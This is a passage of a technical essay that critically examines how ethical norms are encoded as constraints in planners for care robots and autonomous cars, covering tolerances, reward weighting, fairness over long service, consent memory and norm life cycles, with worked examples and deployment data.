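| Duties | tolerance 3 | 16.07 | 16.52 | 24.30 |
| Duties | tolerance 6 | 11.96 | 11.80 | 21.37 |
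| Duties | tolerance 9 | 7.91 | 7.15 | 18.87 |
| Exemplars | cautious | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
| Exemplars | cautious and proactive | 40.89 | 94.43 | 30.28 |

Two of the rows are identical. Forbidding both kinds of state (divine command theory) reduces performance exactly as much as imitating cautious drivers (virtue ethics) in all three tasks. The prohibitions allow low or normal speed in light traffic and only low speed in heavy traffic. Because the planner favors early arrival, the car drives at normal speed in light traffic and low speed in heavy traffic, as the cautious exemplars do. The two theories produce the same driving here because the designers put the same speeds into both.

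As expected, the duties framework reduces the planner's performance less as the tolerance rises. On the paper's example trip, with a tolerance of 9, the car drives considerately on every road but the first. There it sometimes drives at high speed in light traffic, and it drives at normal speed in heavy traffic. Because the tolerance covers the whole trip, the planner can use all of it on one street. The people who live on that street then bear the extra risk.

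The last row is puzzling. Under the published definition, an action is acceptable if *any* exemplar did it in that state. Every policy that was acceptable with the cautious exemplars alone therefore remains acceptable when the proactive ones are added, so the price cannot rise. Yet it roughly doubles in the first task and more than quadruples in the second. The paper calls the combined set a union and treats the increase as expected.

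On the illustrated trip, the car kept to the cautious speeds and also left the highway, taking five roads instead of three. This suggests that its actions had to match both the cautious and the proactive examples. The experiment therefore seems to have used the intersection of the two sets, or else exemplars who had both virtues, though the paper doesn't say so. A designer would need to know which method was used, because under the published definition, one reckless driver among a thousand good exemplars would make reckless driving permissible wherever he did it.

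None of the simulations includes a collision. They measure how much time compliance adds but not how much harm it prevents, so they can't show whether the benefit justifies a 21% increase in time.

### A study with seven experts

Svegliato and colleagues also asked seven planning and robotics experts, who knew MDPs but had no background in ethics, to make the car meet certain requirements. The car was allowed to drive at high speed in light traffic or at normal speed in heavy traffic at most once per trip on average, and it had to avoid ever driving at high speed in heavy traffic. Each expert did the task twice, in random order, once by changing the reward function and once by filling in the duties framework.

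With the duties framework, all seven policies were optimal and had exactly one violation. With the reward function, most policies either had more than one violation and were faster than the rules allowed, or had less than one and were needlessly slow. Development took a mean of 24 minutes with the framework and 45 with the reward function.

A study of seven people can show very little about development time. The 21-minute difference in means adds up to 147 minutes across the group, so one or two people who got badly stuck could account for most of it, and the paper reports only the means. The difference in quality is harder to attribute to chance, since every policy written with the framework succeeded and most of the others didn't. But the task suited the duties framework, which has a field for budgets, because "at most once on average" is a budget.

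A penalty in the reward function is a poor way to hit a budget, as the fallen-user example shows. Suppose the designers use only the reward and subtract k points from it for each point of duty penalty. The value becomes 6 + 0.16x − k(1 + 0.36x). The robot always waits if k is below 4/9 and always calls if k is above it. At exactly 4/9 every policy is equally good, including the one that meets the tolerance of 1.36, but nothing makes the planner choose it. The experts who worked on the reward function faced a similar problem on several roads at once, so it is no surprise that they overshot or undershot.

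The study also gave the experts the numerical requirements, so the 24 minutes don't include the time needed to choose them. The study provides no evidence of how well ethicists or carers could use the tool.

### Zero risk and noisy machines

The forbidden-states constraint requires that the robot have no chance of entering a forbidden state. Suppose that after a call the man has a 1% chance of getting worse before help arrives. Both actions can then lead to *worse*, so the constraint sets x and y to zero, and no policy exists. The constraint rejects calling as well as always waiting, even though the man has a one-in-six chance of ending up worse if the robot always waits, compared with one in a hundred if it calls.

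Almost every action in a home or on a road has some chance of causing harm. The driving experiment avoids this problem because its forbidden states are speeds, which the simulated car controls, rather than collisions, which depend on other people. In the precursor paper, a robot crosses a library and sometimes slips sideways. Svegliato and colleagues gave it duties to be quiet and to keep its distance from people, and it found a longer path that was 15.2% worse for its task. If they had forbidden the squares next to readers, the robot could not have used any aisle where it might slip into one of those squares.

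Designers can set small probabilities to zero in the model, but then the guarantee holds only in the model, and its value depends on what they rounded away. Or they can limit the expected number of entries into the forbidden state, which amounts to a single duty with a penalty of 1 and a small tolerance. The second option seems better only if someone is willing to defend the chosen limit, since it replaces an absolute prohibition with a permitted level of risk.

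### How much of each theory is left

Svegliato and colleagues call their frameworks simplified and say they may not capture every nuance of the theories, but in some cases the frameworks omit something central. In divine command theory, an act is right or wrong because God commands or forbids it. The encoding keeps only a list of states to avoid and doesn't represent who forbids them. In the sample code on the npm page for *morality*, the researchers' software library, that list is 0, 4, 10, which are three squares on a small grid. The encoding also can't express positive commands, such as a command to visit the sick.

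W. D. Ross, who introduced prima facie duties in 1930, thought that duties compete in each situation and that the weightier one determines what a person ought to do. *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics* (Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit) builds on a similar account, in which reasons of different weights interact to make an action required, forbidden or permissible. A tolerance for a whole trip, by contrast, lets the car neglect its duty of care on an ordinary street just to arrive sooner, as long as some tolerance is left. Ross would consider this wrong, because no other duty competes with the duty of care there.

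Virtue ethics probably loses the most when encoded this way. A virtuous person acts for good reasons and can handle situations nobody has met before, whereas the encoding only records which actions somebody once took in which states. It can also combine half of one exemplar's behaviour with half of another's. For example, one carer may wait before calling for help because she is a nurse and can watch for signs of concussion, while another calls at once because he isn't a nurse. Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and colleagues, in *Toward the Engineering of Virtuous Machines*, remark that it has not been clear whether any version of virtue ethics is rigorous enough to be a goal for machine ethics.

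These losses matter less if the theories' names serve only as labels for three kinds of constraint: a prohibition, a budget and a whitelist. The names mislead only if someone takes them literally and concludes, for example, that a car with a whitelist is virtuous. Each kind of constraint is useful for some norms. "Never enter the bathroom while someone is washing" is a prohibition on a state, and "don't interrupt more than twice a day" is a budget.

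### Other people in the model

None of these three frameworks represents any agent except the robot. Pedestrians appear in the car's model only as light or heavy traffic. Nashed and colleagues extend the approach to ethical theories that require the planner to consider how particular people fare. They call the set of agents whose welfare counts the *moral community*. The model of each member i has a set of states and a value function Vᵢ that measures how well off the member is in each state. Two other functions estimate which state the member is probably in and how the robot's actions change that state. A system is *inclusive* if it models every member of the community, *selective* if it models only some, and *exclusive* if it models none.

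They encode three more ideas, each with a tolerance τ:

- *Act utilitarianism*: in every state, the robot takes an action whose expected total value for the community is within τ of the highest total available.
- *The Golden Rule*: no action lowers any member's expected value by more than τ.
- *The veil of ignorance*: the designers pick features of the situation to ignore, such as which lane a car is in. Wherever the robot's state and a member's state match on everything else, their values must differ by at most τ.

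Their test case is two lanes of cars merging into one. A car with the right of way can either *allow* another car in or *continue*, and every car loses a point for each time step it spends waiting. An unconstrained car always continues. The table shows what a constrained car does in different ranges of the tolerance:

| Principle | No acceptable policy | Always allow | Depends on the state | Always continue |
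|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | – | 0 to 1.8 | 1.8 to 3.8 | from 3.8 |
| Golden Rule | – | – | 0 to 0.48 | from 0.48 |
| Golden Rule, with added accident risk | 0 to 0.5 | – | – | from 0.5 |
| Veil of ignorance over lane | 0 to 1.69 | – | – | from 1.69 |

In the last two rows, either no policy is acceptable or the car behaves exactly as it would without the ethical constraint. These results are for policies without random choices, and the veil can also produce mixed policies. Nashed and colleagues point out that an unrealizable result is still useful because it makes designers reconsider whether to automate the task. But if designers respond by raising the tolerance until the program finds an acceptable policy, the car will be labeled ethical while behaving as it would without the constraint.

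The utilitarian principle always has an acceptable policy, because some action must have the highest total, and this can hide errors. When the researchers replaced the function that predicts the car's effect on others with one that treats every outcome as equally likely, the utilitarian car always continued, whatever the tolerance. With that function, every action seems to affect other people equally, so every action counts as the best one for them. The solver gives no warning, and an observer who sees the car go first can't tell whether its model of other drivers is sound or useless.

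The encodings also change the theories. In the merging test, the community consists only of the other vehicles, so the utilitarian total leaves out the car's own passengers, although classical utilitarianism counts everyone. This helps to explain why the car always gives way at low tolerances. Nashed and colleagues warn that the price of morality under this principle may have no upper limit. The veil-of-ignorance constraint compares the car's value with fixed values for the other drivers, so the car can satisfy it by making itself worse off without making anyone else better off. John Rawls devised the veil of ignorance to ask which principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know their place in it, and they seem unlikely to choose a principle that can be satisfied this way.

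Raising the tolerance doesn't always lower the price of morality, even when it changes the policy. The price is the largest loss in any state, so a policy can improve in other states without changing the price.

The planner found its policies in under a second with about 100 states and four other agents, and the researchers ran cases with up to 14 agents and over 1,700 states each. Finding out who belongs in the community and what they value takes much longer than this computation. Nashed and colleagues say it requires meetings with the people affected, and that crowdsourced surveys are too general to replace those meetings.

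### Putting the ethics in the reward instead

Designers could instead reward good conduct, penalise bad conduct, and let the planner maximise the total. They would then have to put a number on moral harm, as in the fallen-user case, and Svegliato and colleagues also object that small changes to a reward function can cause large changes in behaviour. *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* (2019) argues that adjusting utilities until the behaviour looks right assumes that morality is about consequences, which is not how most people see it. It concludes that explicit norms should restrict what the system may choose.

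Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2021), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*, show that the reward method can nonetheless come with a guarantee. They work in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns a policy by trial and error from rewards. Their agent has three reward functions: R₀ for its task, R_N, which is negative when it violates a norm, and R_E, which is positive when it does something praiseworthy. They call a policy *ethical* if no other policy does better on R_N or on R_E, and *ethical-optimal* if it also does best on R₀ among the ethical policies. The problem, which they call ethical embedding, is to find a weight w such that an agent maximising

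R₀ + w(R_N + R_E)

will always end up with an ethical-optimal policy.

The workshop version, *Guaranteeing the Learning of Ethical Behaviour through Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, gives the full proof that such a weight exists whenever an ethical policy exists. An unethical policy may beat the ethical ones at a low weight because it does better on the task, but it scores lower on the ethical rewards, so it loses once w passes some threshold. A finite MDP has finitely many policies that make no random choices, so one of these thresholds is the largest, and any w above it leaves only ethical policies optimal.

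Their example is a grid in which an agent finds rubbish blocking its way. It earns 20 for reaching its goal and loses 1 for every other step. It gets 10 for pushing the rubbish into a bin and −10 for throwing it at another agent. Three policies matter:

| Policy | Task value | Norm value | Praise value | Best when w is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| throw the rubbish at the other agent | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | below 0.24 |
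| avoid hitting the other agent | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 to 0.7 |
| put the rubbish in the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | above 0.7 |

The last boundary is where 0.59 + 2.4w = 2.27, so w = 0.7. In the workshop version, which has two bins and a slightly unpredictable second agent, the lower boundary moves to 0.52 but the upper one stays at 0.7. With w = 0.71, an agent using a standard learning algorithm settled on the civic policy within 1,500 episodes.

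The guarantee depends on strong assumptions, including that an ethical policy exists. The researchers describe this as the principle that "ought implies can", but their definition is stronger because it requires a single policy to be best on both norms and praise. A care robot might be able to comfort two distressed residents, but reach one of them only by entering a private room uninvited. The robot would enter the room under the most praiseworthy policy but not under the one that best follows the norms, so no policy is ethical in their sense and the theorem doesn't apply. The theorem therefore leaves out cases where norms conflict with good deeds, which is where designers most need help.

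Maximising praise is also an odd ideal. If the agent could take rubbish out of the bin and put it back, an ethical policy might have to do so repeatedly unless someone had thought to penalise this behaviour.

The weight also depends on the scale of the task rewards. If the designers multiplied all the task rewards by ten, w would have to exceed 7 instead of 0.7, and an agent still using 0.71 would not put the rubbish in the bin. A constraint on forbidden states would need no change. Recomputing the weight requires a model of the environment, and designers who have one could have imposed the constraint directly. The advantage of embedding is that, once the weight is set, any ordinary learning algorithm can learn the behaviour.

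The two methods give the same result for strict prohibitions that some policy can satisfy. In the original fallen-user model, lowering the reward for *worse* from −10 to anything below −11.6 makes the robot call at once, just as forbidding the state does. The results differ for budgets, where the constraint is clearly better because of the problem the seven experts ran into.

They also disagree when no policy is acceptable, where the reward method has the advantage because a reward function can rank bad options. In the version where calling carries a 1% risk, the forbidden-states planner returns nothing, while a planner with a heavy penalty for *worse* makes the call. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) argues more generally that an agent which maximises a non-moral reward under ethical constraints has no moral reward function, and so gives us no principled basis for calling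 its behaviour moral or immoral. That goes too far for the systems described here, since ρ separates acceptable policies from unacceptable ones and anybody can inspect it. But ρ doesn't rank the unacceptable ones. An unrealizable result is a helpful warning during design, but a robot that has to replan at night with the man already on the floor needs some ranking of the options that remain.

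## Why long operation changes what a constraint guarantees

A planner's constraint limits what a robot may do during the period the planner's model covers. For a car crossing a town, that period is a few minutes. A care robot may serve for years, and over that time the same constraint can permit conduct its designers never meant to allow.

### Small risks and distant penalties

Suppose a care robot has a 1 in 1,000 chance each day of breaking some norm, such as entering a room after the resident has asked it to stay out. If the days are independent, the chance of at least one violation in five years (1,825 days) is 1 − 0.999^1825, or about 84%. To bring that down to 1%, the designers would have to cut the daily risk to about 1 in 180,000.

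The independence assumption is convenient but probably false, since a robot that misreads a resident's closed door today is likely to misread it again tomorrow. If violations cluster, five years without one becomes more likely, but the expected number is still 1.8, so the residents who suffer any violations suffer more of them.

Discounting adds a different problem. Let each violation carry a penalty of 1, with a discount factor of 0.99. A robot that behaves perfectly for 500 steps and then violates the norm at every step forever has a total discounted penalty of

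0.99^500 / (1 − 0.99) ≈ 0.66.

A robot that commits a single violation at step 0 has a penalty of 1. A tolerance of 0.7 would reject this robot but accept the first one, which stops behaving well after eight hours and twenty minutes if each step lasts one minute.

A discounted tolerance also works more like a limit on the rate of violations than on their total number. With the same discount factor and a tolerance of 1, the robot may violate the norm in a random 1% of its steps for as long as it runs, because 0.01 / (1 − 0.99) = 1. With one-minute steps, that is about 14 violations a day, rather than one in total.

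In the duties framework of Svegliato and colleagues, the planning constraint discounts penalties that the principle counts in full. The difference can be small on a short trip, but a care robot has no destination at which the sum stops. Any policy that keeps occasionally neglecting a duty has an infinite undiscounted penalty, so it fails the principle however large the tolerance, yet it can still pass the constraint. Raising the discount factor helps only if it is extremely close to 1. With one-minute steps, it would have to be about 0.9999997 for a violation five years from now to count half as much as one now.

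### Totals, averages and windows

Designers could instead limit the total, for example to ten unnecessary bedroom entries over the robot's whole service. If the limit applies only to the expected total, a policy with a 50% chance of making no entries and a 50% chance of making twenty will satisfy it. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies a stricter version, in which the running total must never exceed the limit in any run. Its method adds the running total to the state, and ideally keeps only the combinations of state and total that a policy within the limit could reach.

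Hard totals work poorly over long service. The robot may use up all ten entries in its first month and then be unable to make even a useful one for years. A total that suits one year of service is also far too strict if the family keeps the robot for six.

In a constrained MDP, the planner maximises one quantity, such as task reward, subject to limits on others, such as the share of visits with a violation. If that share is a long-run average, the limit adjusts to the length of service, but any finite number of violations averages to zero. A robot could therefore violate a norm on every visit for five years and still meet a 5% limit, provided that in the model it behaves well forever afterwards. Discounting would count those early violations, but it gives almost no weight to the later years.

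Expected averages can also hide differences between households. Suppose a supplier sends a robot to one of two homes with equal probability. The robot violates a norm on 10% of visits in the first home, which is cramped, and never in the second. The expected average is 5%, but neither household experiences that rate. *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints* instead requires the average to stay below the limit with probability one, which would rule out this policy for any limit below 10%.

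*On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) gives another reason to prefer that requirement. When the limits are on expected frequencies, the only optimal policy can break Bellman's principle of optimality, which requires the rest of an optimal plan to be optimal from whatever state the robot has reached. For example, a planner that started afresh in the cramped home with a 5% limit would have to change the robot's conduct. The original plan keeps that conduct because it offsets the violations there against good behaviour in the other home, where this robot will never work.

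*Linear Bandits under Exact Sliding-Window Constraints* (Hosseini, Abbasi-Yadkori and Vakili, 2026) studies limits that every block of *w* consecutive actions must satisfy. If *w* is 1, the limit applies to each action separately, and if *w* is the length of the whole run, the limit can cap the total. "At most two interruptions in any 24 hours" falls between these cases. It is stricter than two per calendar day, which would allow four between 11.50 p.m. and 12.10 a.m. It also applies in the same way in the fifth year as in the first, so sliding windows seem the best fit for norms about nuisance.

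When limits apply over windows of time, a robot that has broken no rule can still reach a point where it must break one. Suppose it must check on a resident at least once every 12 hours but may enter her room at most twice in any 24. It makes its first check at hour 0 and its second at hour 11, an hour earlier than necessary. Its next check is due by hour 23, which would be its third entry within 24 hours, so it must break one of the rules. The planner of Hosseini and colleagues avoids this by allowing only moves that leave it able to satisfy every remaining window. They also prove that a learner can get stuck with a poor routine because every path to a better one would break the limit.

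The exact guarantee covers only the system's own choices. A robot can count its entries in advance, but it doesn't have the same control over how often a resident gets upset.

### Limits for each person

None of these limits depends on whom the robot wrongs. If a care home robot visits twenty residents equally often, and violates a norm on every visit to one woman but never with anyone else, its average violation rate is exactly 5%. A planner could well arrive at this policy. If violations save time, it will put them where they save the most, perhaps on visits to the resident who speaks most slowly. The simulated car also used up its tolerance on one street, but only for one trip, whereas the robot would wrong this woman for years.

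The remedy is to set a separate limit for each of the twenty residents. Limits on expected averages add little computation, because the model already represents which resident the robot is visiting and each limit adds one linear constraint. Limits on what has actually happened to each person require much more, because the state must then include a record for every resident.

Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, prove that with exact totals, the number of values to track per person grows in proportion to time, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of people. With counts from 0 to 100 for twenty residents, there are about 10^40 combinations. They propose a record that fades:

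Zₜ = γₚ Zₜ₋₁ + uₜ,

where uₜ is what the person received at step t and γₚ is below 1. However long the robot runs, Z can't exceed the largest possible u divided by 1 − γₚ, which is 10 if u is at most 1 and γₚ is 0.9. The combinations still multiply with each extra person, but no longer with time. In their experiments, a learning agent found fair policies with fading records and failed with exact totals as the horizon lengthened.

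Kumar and Yeoh also argue that forgetting can be fairer. If Alice has had a service to herself for ten steps when Bob arrives, an agent that equalises exact totals may serve only Bob until he catches up. New residents arrive in care homes regularly, so this is a real objection to exact totals of benefits, but it is less convincing for wrongs. With daily steps and γₚ = 0.9, a violation keeps only about 4% of its weight after a month. Kumar and Yeoh point out that people forgive old wrongs, but when to forgive is usually up to the person wronged.

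Two groups can also receive equal totals after unequal waits. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) compares two ways of delivering 80,000 vaccines over four months. In one, country A gets 20,000 in each of the first two months and country B gets the same in each of the last two. In the other, both get 10,000 every month. Each country ends with 40,000 under either plan, but a monthly check shows that the first plan favours A. The paper therefore distinguishes fairness at the end from fairness at regular intervals and fairness at every step.

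### Consent, promises and repair

The fallen-user rule in Calinescu and colleagues has the robot look up assent at the moment, with time limits in minutes. But a resident might consent to a bedroom camera for thirty days and withdraw that consent after ten. Whether the robot may record now depends on conversations from weeks ago, so the state must include a memory of them.

Alamdari and colleagues describe a general way to construct the memory. It has a finite set of values, a starting value, and a rule that updates the current value using the robot's latest action and the resulting state. They prove that some such memory suffices exactly when the quantity to be tracked takes finitely many values and a machine with a fixed number of internal states could recognise the histories that lead to each value. "She consented in the last thirty days and has not withdrawn" meets these conditions, but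 "Every resident has had the same number of visits" does not, because the gap between two residents' counts can grow without limit. If the robot has a known retirement date, the counts are limited and it can store them, given enough memory.

The room needed varies enormously:

| Norm | What the robot must remember | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| no more than ten breaches ever | a count that stops at 11 | 12 |
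| a fairness check every seven days | the day in the cycle | 7 |
| camera consent that lasts 30 days | whole days left | 31 |
| the same consent, timed to the minute | minutes left | 43,201 |
| at most two interruptions in any 24 hours | which of the last 23 hours had one | 277 |
| up to five promises, each due within 24 hours | hours left on each | 9,765,625 |
| equal visits for twenty residents | a count of up to 100 for each | about 10^40 |

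These numbers multiply when a robot has several norms. Thirty-day consent, the limit on interruptions and the five promises together turn each physical state into about 84 billion states. *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett, 2023) describes the resulting trade-off. A policy can't respond to a morally relevant factor that the state leaves out, but if the designers include every such factor, the planner may never finish. The paper calls the choice of factors something of a "dark art" and notes that the reasons for it often go unpublished.

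A promise is a norm that the robot itself creates. If it tells a user "I'll remind you at four", it owes him a reminder at four unless he releases it. An entry for "reminder owed" would also fix the earlier mealtime rule, which let the robot postpone lunch and never mention it again. Because every promise adds a way to fail, the planner may make none. The designers may therefore also need a norm about when the robot should make a promise.

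Duties of repair arise only after a breach. For example, a robot that has recorded a resident without her consent ought to delete the recording and tell her. The rule "never record without consent" gives no guidance at that point because, as a temporal-logic formula, it is already false for this run and stays false whatever the robot does next. If the designers add "after any such recording, delete it within an hour" and join the two rules into one formula, that formula is false whether the robot deletes the recording or keeps it. Neufeld, who studies learning agents that must comply with norms, argues that linear temporal logic, the standard version of this language, has limits as a logic for normative reasoning.

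The state can represent repair if it includes a mark for "breach not yet repaired", which the robot clears by making amends. The state also needs a permanent record of the breach, because with only the mark, a robot that made a recording and then deleted it would look as good as one that never made it.

A robot that reads its sensors ten times a second goes through about 26 million cycles in thirty days. Planning over that many steps is infeasible, so engineers split the work between a slow layer and a fast one. The robot maker Astribot describes such a system in *A Glimpse into Long-term Physical Coexistence with Intelligent Robots* (2026). The slow layer keeps the user's preferences, long-term plans and task history, while a fast layer on each robot handles sensor data, maps and movement. Only short summaries pass between them, and the slow layer checks authorisation before it sends out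 a task.

Consent fits in the slow layer, but if it is checked only when a task starts, it may expire before the task ends. If a two-hour recording begins at 11 p.m. and consent expires at midnight, the second hour is a violation unless the fast layer also has the expiry time.

### What 104 days of operation involved

*The STRANDS Project* (Hawes, Burbridge and colleagues, 2016) reports on four deployments of wheeled robots, two in a large care facility for older people in Vienna and two in offices with the security company G4S. The care robots guided visitors, showed the menu and the news on a screen, and helped with walking therapy.

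| Deployment | Total running time | Separate runs | Longest run | Share of permitted time spent on tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care 2014 | 20 days 19 hours | 18 | 7 days 3 hours | 39% |
| Security 2014 | 21 days | 18 | 6 days 19 hours | 18% |
| Care 2015 | 27 days 8 hours | 5 | 15 days 6 hours | 54% |
| Security 2015 | 35 days 3 hours | 2 | 28 days | 51% |

A run ended when the robot failed beyond recovery or an expert had to step in. In 2014, most failures came from software that crashed or locked up. Of the seven runs in 2015, one ended when a decorator switched the robot off, two because of bugs in the project's own software, and four because of other faults. The 28-day run, two days short of the target, ended when the motors stopped responding to commands.

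The long runs also depended on bystanders. Whenever something pressed the robot's bumper, a safety cut-off disabled the motors, and the robot had to ask people nearby, by voice and on its screen, to push it clear. The 2015 deployments logged 325 such recovery attempts in about 62 days, roughly five a day. In 148 of them, the robot failed again within a minute or a metre. Across all kinds of navigation failure, 900 of 2,288 recovery attempts succeeded. A bystander's push did not end a run, because it took no expertise. In a flat with one frail occupant, there may be nobody who can push the robot, and a limit on interruptions would have to allow for these requests.

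The project's software restarted crashed components automatically, which works well for navigation. But a component that held a promise or a withdrawal of consent only in working memory would lose it on restart, so these records have to be kept in permanent storage. The robots also logged which routes failed and when, and used the logs to update the MDP they used to plan routes. Their policies therefore changed during service, so a proof about the policy on installation day may not apply to the policy a month later.

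Hawes and colleagues say that their measures don't capture the quality of the service. The measures don't capture compliance with norms either. Even if the robots had broken no norm in the 104 days, that record would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a daily risk of violation of nearly 3%. To support a claim that the daily risk is at most 1 in 1,000, one robot would need about 3,000 days without a violation, or more than eight years.

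### Harms that no single action causes

Suppose that each day of mealtime reminders makes a man 0.2% less likely to remember lunch by himself (an invented figure). After a year, he is less than half as likely to remember as at the start, since 0.998^365 ≈ 0.48. A Golden Rule constraint that forbids any action that makes anyone more than 1% worse off would allow every reminder.

The limit therefore has to apply to the accumulated loss, so the state must include the man's skill. The robot can't observe his skill while it reminds him of every meal, because he never gets the chance to remember on his own. It would have to skip a reminder now and then to see whether he comes to the table, which seems reasonable for lunch but much less so for heart medicine.

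Field evidence on lost skills is limited. The New Hampshire pilots, with five families, can reveal complaints, such as that of the man who came to resent his shoe reminder. They can't show whether reminders erode memory, because people with dementia tend to lose memory over a six-month pilot anyway. To find out, researchers would need far more families and a comparison group without robots.

The rest of the household can come to depend on the robot too. Each time Brenda Marquis leaves her husband with the robot without trouble, the next outing is easier to justify. But if a family gives up its arrangement with a neighbour after a year of this, a breakdown could leave it worse off than if it had never had the robot. The longest run in the Vienna care home was 15 days, much shorter than the year in this example.

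Designers can't detect the problem from usage figures. During the 2015 care deployment, the robot learned where and when people tended to use its screen, and the number of successful interactions per day rose. Hawes and colleagues thought from watching on site that the robot's choices helped, but they had no control group. Designers would hope for such a rise, but the count would also rise if residents started using the robot instead of asking the staff or one another.

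Privacy erodes in a similar way, and the STRANDS data give some measure of it. In the 2015 security deployment, the robot recorded 42,850 tracks of people walking, with an average length of 2.44 metres. One track reveals almost nothing, but every night the robot grouped a selection of the day's tracks into typical movements. When someone later moved in an unusual way, it could approach and ask them to confirm their identity with a card reader.

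The researchers tested how well the robot could identify a person's type of movement from the first fifth of the track. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.29 after the first week of data and 0.53 after five weeks. Each new track was as harmless as the one before, but together the tracks revealed more and more about how people in that office behaved. Checking only whether each recording is permissible would not detect this. Deleting tracks after a week would limit what the collection reveals, but it would probably also keep the robot's predictions close to their first-week score.

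## Norms that start, lapse and change during service

A norm can stay in a robot's rule set for years but apply only some of the time. For example, a quiet-hours norm may apply from nine in the evening to seven in the morning, and lapse permanently when the resident who asked for it moves out. A robot in long service has to know which norms are in force at each moment, and it will probably end its service with different norms than it started with.

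*A Computational Framework for Norm-Aware Reasoning in Autonomous Systems* (Krishnamoorthy, 2019) gives each norm a life cycle. A norm becomes *active* when its activation condition fits the current state. While the norm is active, the robot might violate it, or another active norm might contradict it. The norm *expires* when its deactivation condition holds, but it stays in the robot's knowledge base and can become active again later, whereas a *revoked* norm is obsolete.

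The formal definition has eight parts, ⟨ν, Σ, φₙ, φₐ, φ_d, σ, δ, π⟩. Quiet hours might look like this:

| Symbol | Meaning | Quiet hours |
|---|---|---|
| ν | obligation, prohibition or permission | prohibition |
| Σ | states to which the norm can apply | anywhere in the home |
| φₙ | what it obliges, forbids or permits | the robot is doing a noisy task |
| φₐ | activation condition | the clock reaches 9 p.m. |
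| φ_d | deactivation condition | the clock reaches 7 a.m. |
| σ | sanction: a penalty, and perhaps a limit on later actions | −20 |
| δ | authority that issued it | the resident |
| π | priority over other norms | below fire safety |

The planner adds the penalties to the task reward, so the robot may break any norm when the reward for doing so exceeds the penalty. Krishnamoorthy intends this and wants robots to reason about whether to comply. The idea of a sanction comes from fines and lost driving licences. Nobody fines a care robot, so its penalties are only the designers' estimates of how much each breach matters.

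### Planning with only the active norms

A planner that considers every norm at once has to record the status of each one in the state. If each norm is either active or inactive, 20 norms multiply the number of states by 2²⁰, so a task with 1,000 states grows to more than a billion. Krishnamoorthy, Luo and colleagues built a full model of this kind for comparison in *A Computational Framework for Integrating Task Planning and Norm Aware Reasoning*, and could not solve it for more than 20 norms on a machine with 128 GB of memory. The ALMI care robot has nearly twice that many rules, 39. The planner must also solve a full model again whenever anyone adds or revokes a norm.

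Their alternative, the *Modular Normative MDP*, relies on few norms being active together. Before service, the designers solve the task with no norms. They then solve it again with the penalties for each single norm, and for each combination of norms that can apply in the same state, and store all the resulting policies. During service the robot repeats four steps:

1. It works out which norms are active.
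2. If two of them conflict, it drops the one with lower priority.
3. It fetches the stored policy for the norms that remain.
4. It takes one action under that policy.

With 20 norms, of which at most two ever overlap, there are at most 211 small models (one without norms, 20 with one norm and 190 with two). If someone revises a norm, only the models that contain it, at most 20, need solving again. The method saves less work as more norms overlap, and if all of them do, it ends up with the full model. Norms in a home probably cluster. If a dozen norms about privacy, quiet, camera consent, medicine and fall response all apply in one bedroom at night, they can combine in 4,095 ways.

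Krishnamoorthy and colleagues ran 50 trials with random transitions and norms. Computing time grew as a power of the number of norms for the modular method and exponentially for the full model. The modular policy earned somewhat less reward than the full one, and a policy that ignored norms earned far less than either. Krishnamoorthy calls the modular policy "only slightly sub-optimal". The comparison could not go beyond 20 norms, so it doesn't show how the modular policy performs on the larger problems the method is meant for. Reward combines task success with penalties, so a lower score could mean longer routes or more violations, and neither work reports violations separately.

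### The cost of ignoring a norm until it applies

The roadway experiments show how some of the reward is lost. A simulated car has to reach a goal across four parallel highways, with norms about direction, speed and stop signs. It slows down where a limit applies and stops at the sign. In a hospital emergency, a permission with higher priority lets it speed and skip the stop. But in a run with only direction norms, the car heads for the second highway and then has to loop back to the third. Its model contains the third highway's direction norm but not the second's, so nothing in the model steers the car away from the second highway until it gets there.

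A detour only delays a car, but a care robot can do something it cannot undo. Suppose that at 8.30 p.m. a robot can either clean the hall, which takes 40 minutes and is worth 10, or clean the kitchen, which takes 25 minutes and is worth 6. Quiet hours are not yet active, so it picks the hall and piles up the chairs. At nine quiet hours begin, and the robot switches to a model that includes them. Finishing would now be worth 10 − 20 = −10, while stopping and leaving the chairs in the way is worth −4, so it stops. With the full model, the robot would have chosen the kitchen. The modular planner checks whether norms may become active in the most promising next states, but it missed quiet hours because they were half an hour away.

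A robot can easily account for norms that start at set times by planning with every norm that will become active before its task ends. It can't do this for norms triggered by a fire or a fall, because nobody knows when those will happen. For these, the planner would need at least a rough probability that the norm will become active.

Switching between policies can also trap the robot in a loop. One policy may send it from the hall to the kitchen, where different norms are active and another policy sends it back. When the robot detects that it is repeating the same action in the same state, it switches to a model that contains all the norms involved. Krishnamoorthy and colleagues say this guarantees that it won't fall into the same loop again. However, their algorithm stores a combined model only for norms that can apply in the same state, and these loops arise between norms that apply in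 different states. The robot would therefore probably lack the model it needs and have to compute it on the spot.

### Predicting which norms are active

The first step, working out which norms are active, is hard in a home because designers cannot list every situation. Krishnamoorthy uses a *context tree*, a series of yes-or-no questions about what the robot observes. In a small example, the first question is whether the hallway is on fire. If it is, the next questions are whether the owner is there and whether she is walking towards the fire. If she is, the norm of protecting her becomes active. Otherwise, the robot puts out the fire. Each question has a provisional answer, so a robot that runs out of time or can't see the owner can act on what it knows so far.

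A standard learning algorithm builds the tree from experiments in which people rated the priority of each kind of norm from 1 to 7 in each household scenario. It puts the most informative questions first, and in this data the first question was whether there is danger. A norm counts as active if its predicted priority passes a threshold. The prediction is an average, so a 4 can mean that everyone gave a 4 or that half gave 1 and half gave 7. When people are split like that, a robot that follows the average may suit nobody in the house.

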